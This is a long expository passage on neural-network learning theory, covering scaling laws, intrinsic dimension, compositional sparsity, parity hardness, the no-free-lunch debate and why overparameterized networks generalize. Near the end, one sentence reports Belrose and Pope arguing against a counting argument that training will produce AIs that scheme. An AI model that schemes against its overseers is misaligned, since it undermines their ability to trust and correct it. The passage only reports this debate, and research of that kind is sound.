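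In their argument, a network divides a d-dimensional manifold into small cells of width h and fits a simple function in each one. This takes about h^(−d) cells, so the number of parameters N is proportional to h^(−d). Networks whose units replace negative values with zero compute functions made of flat pieces. A flat piece misses a smoothly curved function by an amount proportional to h², so the squared error is proportional to h⁴. Writing h in terms of N gives

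L ∝ N^(−4/d)

and therefore α ≈ 4/d. The usual loss for classifiers and language models has the same exponent, apart from a constant that no model can remove, because it too grows with the square of small errors. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, which would explain why improvement continues so steadily over such a large range of sizes.

Strictly, the prediction is that α is at least about 4/d, since a function with simple structure may be easier to fit. Sharma and Kaplan tested this in three settings:

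- They trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The value of 4/α closely matched the intrinsic dimension measured inside the students.
- Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also matched the prediction well.
- For GPT-2, 4/α was about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This satisfies the inequality and is far from equality.

Another test used the summed outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, one with three and one with six. The measured dimension of the combined data was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the scaling exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone. A student can learn the two functions separately, so the number of parameters it needs depends on the harder one. This is direct evidence that the structure of the task can matter more than the total dimension of the data.

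*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the account to the exponent for the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, merging the classes of an image dataset into broader ones hardly changed that exponent, which suggests that it depends more on the images than on the labels.

Other explanations don't rely on intrinsic dimension. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills in order of usefulness. If the k-th most useful skill contributes to the loss in proportion to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). The exponent then depends on how common the skills are. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The average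 squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so the loss from overlap falls as 1/m for a wide range of data. They found roughly this pattern in open language models.

All three mechanisms produce power laws, so observing a power law does not show which one produced it. The 4/d account makes a sharper prediction when d can be measured independently. It has done best with artificial teachers and small image classifiers, and its tests on language have been the least informative.

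### Text and the layers of a network

Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension in a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce, instead of in raw data. In GPT-2 they found a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 90 or more across different passages. They took this as a sign that one number may not describe text well. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the internal states of language models during reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, whatever the subject or the size of the model.

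*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives strong reasons to distrust such figures. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension of data can't increase when the data passes through a function that cannot stretch distances by more than some fixed factor, and almost every layer of a standard network is such a function. Yet published estimates usually rise over the early layers, so even the direction of change is wrong. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they ran 10,000 passages through three language models.

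The estimates rose in the early layers because distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards one. The estimates closely tracked how evenly the variation is spread over the available directions, which is a different quantity from intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also point out that a language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs are separate points and their intrinsic dimension, strictly defined, is zero.

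This criticism weakens the evidence from GPT-2 more than the evidence from random teachers, where Sharma and Kaplan knew the number of inputs and found that 4/α rose in proportion to it. The theorem about layers does not apply to estimates made directly on pixels, but those estimates also tend to be too low when the dimension is high.

### Objections to the hypothesis

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which is implausible for most collections of images. An 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, and there may be no path of recognizable digits from a 2 to an 8. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, proposed that images lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. Their estimates of dimension varied widely between classes in five of the six collections they examined. They proved that a common type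 of image generator cannot produce disconnected sets. They then trained a separate generator for each class, using the same total computation as a single generator. The separate generators had better average scores on four of five collections, though the difference on SVHN was within the margin of error. They did worse on CIFAR-100, where each class has few images.

Their proposal refines the hypothesis without weakening its use against the curse of dimensionality. A finite union of manifolds has the dimension of its highest-dimensional part, so the rate of learning still depends on a number far below the pixel count. The differences in dimension between classes also seem to have little practical effect. On CIFAR-100, classes with a higher estimated dimension were harder to classify, but the correlation between dimension and accuracy was only about −0.25.

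Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the lists of numbers that language models use to represent tokens. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a distance r. On a manifold that doesn't curve too sharply, plotting the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, so a sudden change of slope is evidence against a manifold. In each of four models, between 33 and 68 tokens failed the test, out of vocabularies of about 32,000 to 50,000. Many of these tokens are fragments of words. The estimated dimension also varied greatly from token to token. In GPT-2, the middle half of the estimates at short distances ranged from 20 to 531.

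Passing this test doesn't prove that a token is regular, so the small number of failures doesn't show that the rest of the vocabulary is. The test also assumes a limit on curvature, so a very sharply curved manifold could fail it. Robinson and colleagues still make a good case against treating token representations as a smooth surface, as some theories of language models do. Their result matters less for whether text can be learned, because training produces these representations and the box-counting version of the learning rate does not require a manifold.

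A more serious difficulty, proved by Kiani and colleagues, is that low dimension and limited curvature do not guarantee that learning is feasible. They construct a one-dimensional curve that passes through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. A function on this curve can behave like parity, which depends on whether the number of ones in a corner's coordinates is even. Any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent, then needs exponentially many of them. In their experiments, networks failed to learn such functions when the cube had many dimensions, even with fresh data at every step. But 1,000 examples were enough to learn functions on a ten-dimensional sphere, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

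Learning fails on this curve because the curve is exponentially long. The learning rates above contain constants that depend on the size of the manifold, and for this curve they are enormous. Kiani and colleagues also prove that networks of fixed depth are learnable if a feasible number of samples comes close to nearly every part of the manifold. They suspect that real images fall between these two cases, where nobody has proved whether learning is easy or hard.

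### The dimension of the parameters

Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for a property of training that has nothing directly to do with manifolds of data. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced this usage in 2018. They fixed a network's initial parameters θ₀ and trained only a short list of numbers z, with the full parameters given by

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix. The intrinsic dimension of the task is then the smallest length of z with which training reaches about 90% of normal performance. For one network with 199,210 parameters, learning MNIST took about 750.

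Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method in 2020 to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. They adapted RoBERTa, a language model with over a hundred million parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adjusting just 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They also found that larger models tended to need fewer.

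A low figure of this kind means that good parameter settings are plentiful enough for a random low-dimensional slice through parameter space to contain one. The figure depends on the network and its earlier training, whereas the intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the same for every network. The figure of 200 for RoBERTa is therefore not evidence that text has 200 or fewer dimensions, and it can't be used as d in Stone's rate or in the 4/d prediction.

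## Target functions built from small parts

There is a second way around the curse of dimensionality, which depends on the function to be learned and not on the dimension of the data. A function of many inputs may be built from small parts that each use only a few of them. With eight inputs, one example is

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

Each h takes two numbers and returns one. The whole function is a binary tree that combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number is left. A tree with d inputs has d − 1 parts in log₂ d levels.

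Such functions have compositional sparsity. In the definition that Danhofer and colleagues use, the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in d, and the number of inputs to each part stays below a fixed constant. One part can pass its output to several others as long as there are no loops, so the parts need not form a tree.

### Shallow and deep networks

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compared how many units two kinds of network need to approximate a function to within ε at every input. For functions of d inputs with smoothness s, a shallow network (one hidden layer) needs on the order of ε^(−d/s) units. If the function is a binary tree with parts of smoothness s, a deep network with the same tree structure needs about

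(d − 1) ε^(−2/s)

With 16 inputs, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the estimates are 10^16 units for the shallow network and 15 × 100 = 1,500 for the deep one, up to constants. The deep network needs far fewer because each part has only two inputs, so approximating a part takes about ε^(−2/s) units whatever the size of the tree. Errors pass up the tree, but each part has a limited slope, so it multiplies an incoming error by at most a constant.

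The 10^16 figure is the best possible for a shallow network that must handle every function of 16 inputs with s = 1, while the 1,500 figure covers only trees. In principle a shallow network could do better on trees alone, so showing a real gap between shallow and deep networks requires a separate proof. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) gives one for multiplication. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^d units to multiply d inputs, which is 65,536 for 16 inputs. A deep network can multiply them in pairs with about four units per multiplication, or roughly 60 in total.

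Even so, *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, 2023) reports a warning from Mhaskar that such approximation theorems are too crude to show that depth is necessary. Shallow networks can sometimes avoid the dependence on dimension too, unless the theorem also requires a way to construct the approximation from values of the target function.

Poggio and colleagues also trained two networks on CIFAR-10: an ordinary convolutional network and a version that learned separate small detectors for each position. Both clearly outperformed networks whose units were connected to the whole image. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the small size of the detectors, and less from reusing them across positions.

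### How much data the parts require

Stone's rate concerns examples, not units. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a version of it for functions built from parts. If each part has smoothness s of at least 1 and depends on at most t inputs, a suitable deep network can reach a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s+t))

apart from logarithmic factors. This is Stone's rate with t in place of d. For the tree with 16 inputs and s = 1, a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times as much data. For an arbitrary function with the same smoothness and number of inputs, it takes a billion times as much. If the parts differ in difficulty, the hardest one sets the rate.

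Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can do substantially better on this class, and that some standard methods do much worse. Wavelet methods, which add up building blocks fixed in advance, are one example. If the target is a rough function of the sum of all d inputs, the error of a wavelet method falls no faster than Stone's rate for d inputs, while a network can achieve the rate for one input. The result for networks assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible error on the training data, which nobody has proved for gradient descent in general. Schmidt-Hieber called it only "conceivable" that many practical problems have this structure.

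Symmetry is one example of such structure. A task has a symmetry if some change to the input never changes the answer. In Gilmer and colleagues' task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point is on, rotating the point about the centre does not change the answer. When a task has a symmetry, we can write the target as h(g(x)), where g discards the irrelevant information and h computes the answer from what is left. For the spheres, g is the squared distance from the centre.

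If engineers know the symmetry, they can build g into the network. Otherwise, the network has to learn both g and h. *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jacot, Choi and Wen, 2024) showed that the harder of the two then determines how fast error falls as data is added. In one of their experiments, g reduced 15 inputs to 3 and had eight derivatives, while h had only two. Their theory predicts that cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. For the same cut, a learner that treated the task as a single function of 15 inputs with two derivatives would need about 56,000 times as much.

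Deep networks learned faster than shallow networks and kernel methods, at roughly the predicted rates. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and training that finds the best possible parameters. Jacot and colleagues acknowledge that finding those parameters should be hard in general.

### Every efficiently computable function

Poggio makes a much broader claim: every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has compositional sparsity. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives this argument:

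1. At any fixed precision, the inputs and outputs are strings of bits.
2. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, calculates the function in a polynomial number of steps. Each step depends on only a few symbols.
3. Writing out all the steps gives a circuit with a polynomial number of logic gates, each with at most three inputs.
4. A few network units can imitate each gate, so a deep network of polynomial size can calculate the function.

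The result excludes nearly all functions, because almost every function of d bits needs a circuit of exponential size. But it includes every task that a program can feasibly perform, and some of these are infeasible to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which assumes, as modern cryptography does, that some easily computed functions are infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of a certain polynomial size from examples of its inputs and outputs, even though all these circuits have compositional sparsity.

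So compositional sparsity in this broad sense explains why a network of reasonable size can represent a useful function, but not why training finds the right parameters.

### Parity as a hard case

Parity shows the same gap with a much simpler function. A binary tree can compute the parity of d bits with d − 1 identical parts, each computing whether its two inputs differ. In the usual learning problem, the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, one of 2^d possible subsets. A program written to find parities can usually identify the subset from slightly more than d examples by solving linear equations, but gradient descent usually fails to find it.

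It fails because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) bounds how much the gradient of a network with given parameters varies with the choice of hidden subset. The variance is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of input bits and G depends on how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. For 100 bits, 1/2^d is about 10^(−30). The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, so following it reveals practically nothing about the subset.

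This argument applies to a parity chosen at random, so it doesn't rule out that a particular parity is easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer trained by slightly noisy gradient descent fail to learn any fixed parity of enough bits. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses very few examples per step and starts from specially constructed parameters, which can be chosen without knowing the hidden subset.

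Training can fail by getting stuck at a bad local minimum, where every small change of the parameters increases the loss but much better settings exist elsewhere. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied simplified tree-shaped models that can represent parity exactly. They proved that these models have no bad local minima, as long as the parameters are no larger than the function requires.

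Their analysis suggests that the obstacle is instead saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but can still decrease in some direction. Near a half-learned parity of d bits, moving the parameters a small distance δ lowers the loss by at most about δ^(d/2). For 100 bits and δ = 0.1, that is 10^(−50). Furman and colleagues suspect that other hard functions produce similar flat regions.

### Intermediate steps

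Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity does not guarantee efficient learning, and look for further conditions that would. One is that simple parts of the function give useful information on their own. Take the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where each input is 1 or −1. The last term is the parity of three bits, which would be hard to find alone if there were many more bits. But x₁ is correlated with the output, so a learner can find it first, then x₁x₂, and then the full product. In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved that specialized deep networks, trained one layer at a time, can learn such functions in polynomial time.

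Another condition is that the training data include intermediate results. For parity, a text could list the bits and write down the running answer after each one. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so the learner has just four cases to learn. More generally, Eran Malach proved in 2023 that for every efficiently computable function, there is a dataset with intermediate results from which even a simple next-word predictor can learn it.

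Danhofer and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains many intermediate results, which may help explain why language models can reason. They also conjecture that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, works by replacing one hard function with a series of easy ones. They leave open how much intermediate data is necessary and whether gradient descent can find the parts without it.

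Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, makes the stronger claim that an efficiently computable function is learnable if the data include the inputs and outputs of its parts. This is consistent with the results on parity, because a list of bit strings and final answers leaves out the intermediate results. The condition is demanding, since someone must already have carried out the steps and recorded them. The theorem does not establish which real datasets meet it.

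### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied tasks that deep networks can learn without seeing intermediate steps. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates artificial data in the way that a simple grammar generates sentences:

1. Pick a class, which will be the correct answer.
2. Replace the class with a short string of high-level features, chosen at random from m equivalent strings called synonyms.
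3. Replace each of these features with one of its own m synonyms, made of features from the next level down.
4. Continue for L levels in all. The features at the lowest level are the input.

The lists of synonyms are chosen at random but stay fixed within a task, and no string is a synonym for two different features. If every string is a pair, the input has d = 2^L features.

Suppose there are eight classes, eight features at each level, eight synonyms for each feature and three levels. The model can then generate all 8^8 strings of eight features, or about 17 million inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks need about

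P = c × m^L

training examples, where c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Adding a fourth level doubles the length of the input and squares the number of possible inputs, but the number of examples needed rises only eightfold. In general m^L equals d^(log₂ m), which is a fixed power of d.

The networks can exploit small correlations between parts of the input and the answer. Because the rules are random, each pair of low-level features is somewhat more common in some classes than in others. Synonymous pairs are interchangeable, so within any one class they are equally common. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair appears in each class, replace each pair with a single symbol, and repeat on an input half as long.

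The formula for P comes from the number of examples this counting requires. With v features per level, a pair's frequency varies between classes by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L). In a sample of P examples, random error in the measured frequencies is about √(cmv/P). The variation and the error are equal when P = c × m^L.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks use this method by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the networks' internal activations changed. The activations stopped responding to these swaps at about the training set size where test error fell. Two-layer networks, and deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime where they do not learn new internal features, needed to train on a large fraction of all possible inputs, whose number grows exponentially with d.

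Cagnetta and colleagues then changed the rules so that every low-level pair was equally common in all classes. The tree structure was the same, but deep networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on over 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the smallest case of this altered model, with two classes, two features and two synonyms.

This is good evidence that a tree structure alone is not enough and that learning also depends on whether small parts of the input are correlated with the answer. The model also does not rely on the manifold hypothesis, because its inputs can fill the whole space of possible strings.

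### Tests on images and text

Evidence that real data have this kind of structure is less direct. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. This gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, comparable with what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them, and the resulting range is wide.

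Diffusion models allow a better test. Researchers add some noise to an image or a text, use the model to remove it, and compare the result with the original. If the data are hierarchical, changing one high-level feature should change a block of low-level features together. In work presented in 2025, Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues found such blocks of correlated changes in both images and text. As their hierarchical model predicted, the blocks were largest at a particular noise level.

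*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on the same family of models, proposes using this procedure to extract the hidden hierarchy from real data. It also notes that the Random Hierarchy Model is minimal. In more realistic data, a network would have to resolve uncertainty about how the parts group together, probably by using wider context.

Other evidence comes from a 2025 study, cited by Danhofer and colleagues, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's activations first represented Texas and then led to Austin, so it combined two simpler facts. This shows composition in one kind of question but doesn't show that language as a whole has compositional sparsity.

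Poggio makes a more general prediction about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Removing most of the weights in their feed-forward layers should cause little loss of accuracy, and the number of connections each unit needs should not grow with the width of the network. Poggio cites reports that some models still work after losing up to 99% of their weights. Large networks could also tolerate this loss because they contain many redundant units, so the prediction about width is the more informative test.

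### Explanations from physics

Lin and colleagues argue that much of the simple structure in natural data comes from physics. Physical laws usually involve products of only a few variables, objects directly affect only what is near them, and the same laws apply everywhere. As an example, they consider a microphone recording whose log-probability is a quadratic function of its air-pressure readings. With 1,000 readings, the general formula has about 500,000 coefficients. The number falls to 2,000 if only neighbouring readings interact, and to three if the formula is also the same at every moment.

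Much data also arises through a sequence of simple steps. For example, about ten numbers describing the early universe determine a pattern of density fluctuations, which determines the microwave radiation that reaches Earth. A satellite then records that radiation in about 10^12 measurements. Lin and colleagues proved that an ideal learner can work back to the original numbers one step at a time without losing any further information. A deep network could in principle do the same, with its layers undoing the steps one after another.

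They caution that an arbitrary transformation of the data, or a failure to record some of the variables, can destroy the simple structure. For text, drawings and music, they argue only that human products should be more like the natural world that inspired them than like random functions. That is a fairly weak reason to expect language to be learnable.

Encryption also runs on physical machines through simple local steps, but nobody can feasibly undo those steps without the key. The proof that a learner can work backwards shows that suitable functions exist, but not that they are easy to compute or learn. Physics can therefore explain why natural tasks look nothing like random functions, but not why gradient descent succeeds on them.

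Explaining a network's success by the structure of its task is circular if the only evidence for that structure is the success itself. The physical explanation partly avoids this problem, because physicists established locality and symmetry without reference to neural networks. The Random Hierarchy Model also avoids it, because researchers can measure correlations between features and answers before training a network. The claim about efficiently computable functions does not, because it applies both to tasks that networks learn and to tasks they cannot.

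Most of this theory appeared after deep networks had already succeeded, so it explains a known result. Poggio tentatively predicts from it that computers will reproduce language and abstract reasoning more easily than emotions and drives, which may not break down into small parts. Language models had already succeeded by then. The part about emotions depends on whether the brain processes behind them are efficiently computable, which Poggio treats as an open question.

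## Counting possible functions: no free lunch and overfitting

Two well-known arguments against machine learning depend on weighting every possible function equally. According to the no-free-lunch argument, no learning program is better than any other. According to the overfitting argument, a network with more parameters than training examples will memorize the examples and fail on anything new. The counts behind both arguments are correct, but real tasks and trained networks do not resemble random draws from the functions counted.

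### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, a, b and c, and each has the label 0 or 1. There are then 2³ = 8 functions from inputs to labels. A learner is given the labels 0 for a and 1 for b. Two of the eight functions fit these data, and they give c different labels, so any prediction for c is right under one function and wrong under the other. The same holds for the other three ways of labelling a and b, so every learner labels c correctly under exactly four of the eight functions.

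The earlier coin-toss result about thumbnail images is one case of a general proof. For any input x outside the training data, the functions that fit the data come in pairs that differ only at x. Every learner is right about x for exactly one function in each pair. If all functions have equal weight, every learner's average error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general version that also covers tasks with partly random labels. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning programs, holds back part of the data and picks the program that does best on it. On Wolpert's average over tasks, this does only as well as anti-cross-validation, an absurd method that picks the program that does worst on the held-back data.

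In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue that using equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since under them no number of examples changes the odds for a new input. Wolpert knew this and wrote that he was making no claim about how algorithms compare in practice. But he held that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to justify using different weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert never gave one.

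A weaker version of the theorem doesn't depend on how the possible functions are weighted. For every learner, there is some task on which it does no better than chance, although another learner would succeed. This is because a learner whose error averages 1/2 over the possible functions must have an error of at least 1/2 on some function, and a program that always outputs that function would make no errors on it. So no learner is best on every task, and every learner needs an inductive bias that suits its tasks.

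### The theorem and general intelligence

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, used the no free lunch theorem to argue that an intelligence explosion would not happen. In such an explosion, an AI slightly more capable than people would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far ahead. One step of his argument was that "general" intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems.

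Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with an example about coin tosses. Laplace's rule of succession predicts that, after M heads and N tails, the next toss will be heads with probability

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start. After 1,000 heads in a row, it gives the next toss a 99.9% probability of heads. A learner that instead treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely still gives 50%. Both learners apply the principle of indifference, but only the one that applies it to biases can learn from the tosses. If the coin is fair, that learner still predicts almost as well as the other, because its predictions soon settle near 50%.

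Laplace's rule can be applied to any coin. A person is more general still, and can notice when the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating. Yudkowsky concluded that some learners are more general than others in the kinds of environments that actually occur, even though no learner is better on average over all conceivable environments.

This reply is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. An intelligence explosion would require machines that are much better than people at tasks in this world, and the theorem does not rule that out. But Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. The theorem has no bearing on those arguments, so the reply does not show that an intelligence explosion is possible.

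LeCun revived the dispute in December 2025 when he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and AI models are approximately such systems.

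LeCun answered Hassabis by counting functions. If the optic nerve carries a million bits, a yes-or-no visual task is a function from a million bits to one, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. Specifying every connection in a brain takes at most about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of them, a vanishingly small fraction.

LeCun's count proves that no brain is universal, but neither is any other physical object, so the count cannot show that people are narrow compared with anything else that could exist. A typical function of a million bits can only be described by a table with about 10^301,030 entries, so nobody could ever set it as a task or mark the answers. In the 2007 paper with Bengio, LeCun had used the wiring of the optic nerve to make nearly the opposite point, that the tasks that matter are a tiny, describable subset of all functions.

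Hassabis's claim is also too strong if it means that a single program could learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence that it gets entirely wrong by making each bit the opposite of its prediction. If the program is computable, so is the sequence. Even for tasks that a system can learn in principle, "enough" time and data may be far more than anyone has, as with learning the parity of a hidden subset of bits.

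Hassabis's better evidence is the empirical fact that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This supports broad but limited generality, which LeCun's count does not contradict. They mostly disagreed about what "general" should mean. LeCun based his forecast that human-level AI will not arrive within a year or two on a separate claim, that the real world is too complicated for language models.

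### Capacity bounds

The overfitting argument concerns the functions a network can represent. A learner overfits when it matches accidents of its training data, such as wrong labels, and so does worse on new data. Statisticians have long known that flexible methods are prone to overfitting, and learning theory gives a precise guarantee for methods that are not too flexible.

Suppose a hypothesis space H contains a finite number |H| of functions, and a learner has n random training examples. For any one function chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one function in H is at most |H| times as large. Setting that total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every function in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

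true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With a million functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the added term is only 1.4 percentage points. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2^(53 million) settings, and the added term is about 1,900 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information.

Many hypothesis spaces are infinite, so theorists measure their capacity without counting functions. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points for which the space contains a function matching every possible assignment of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line. No set of four points can be separated in every way, so the VC dimension of straight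 lines in a plane is 3.

A model's VC dimension can differ from its number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, capacity generally grows with the number of parameters.

A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner without this guarantee may still do well on the distributions it actually encounters.

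Many people nevertheless expected failure. In a standard illustration, a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points can pass through every point but may swing wildly in between. With more coefficients than points, infinitely many polynomials fit the data, and almost all of them predict badly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a textbook warning that a model with no training error will typically generalize poorly. The expectation of failure came from statistical practice and teaching, while the theorems only describe when a guarantee is available.

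### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, turned the overfitting argument into an explicit count. They used an earlier experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits:

1. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible problems.
2. The sum can be anything from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers.
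3. The number of functions from problems to answers is 19,999^(10^8), or about 10^430,100,828.
4. The training data contained 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves 19,999^(10^8 − 992) functions, or about 10^430,096,561.

The fraction of the remaining functions that get more than half of the unseen problems right is roughly 10^(−185,000,000). If training picked a function at random from those that fit the data, we would never see a network learn addition from 992 examples, yet the networks did generalize to new problems.

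The count covers all functions, including many that a given network may be unable to represent. A network would need at least 45 million 32-bit parameters to represent every function in the count. Experiments on image classifiers are evidence against the explanation that networks generalize because they can't represent the functions that fit the training data but do poorly on new data.

### Memorizing networks that also generalize

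In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The table shows results without regularization (techniques meant to prevent overfitting). Guessing gives 10% accuracy.

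| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All three networks memorized 50,000 random labels almost perfectly. They also fitted the true labels perfectly, but then did far better than chance on new images. Bounds based only on a network's capacity can't explain this difference, because the capacity is the same in both cases. Any valid bound of this kind has to allow for the 90% error on new images after training on random labels, so it can't explain the much lower error after training on true ones.

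Regularization doesn't explain the result either. Two standard regularization techniques raised Inception's test accuracy only to 89%. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. The networks were learning the real pattern while also memorizing the wrong labels.

Larger networks often generalize better, the opposite of what the overfitting argument predicts. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Near the peak, very few parameter settings fit the data, and those settings must fit every wrong label too. In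 a larger model many more settings fit, so training can find a smoother function.

Wilson traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and it also occurs in simple linear models. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that for several older methods the second descent disappears under a better measure of model size, but they did not make this argument for deep networks.

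The most direct test was an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, described by Belrose and Pope, that deliberately looked for bad solutions. They trained networks to fit the training data while rewarding them for wrong answers on other examples. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Some of the bad networks had parameters close to those of the good one. So networks can represent bad solutions that fit the data, but ordinary training does not produce them. Belrose and Pope use this result against a similar counting argument, which concludes that training will probably produce AIs that scheme.

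### A bias towards simple functions

The leading explanation is that networks have a strong inductive bias towards simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network that takes seven bits and outputs one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues set the network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time.

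If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128)

By this formula, the most common function appears about 1.1% of the time. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

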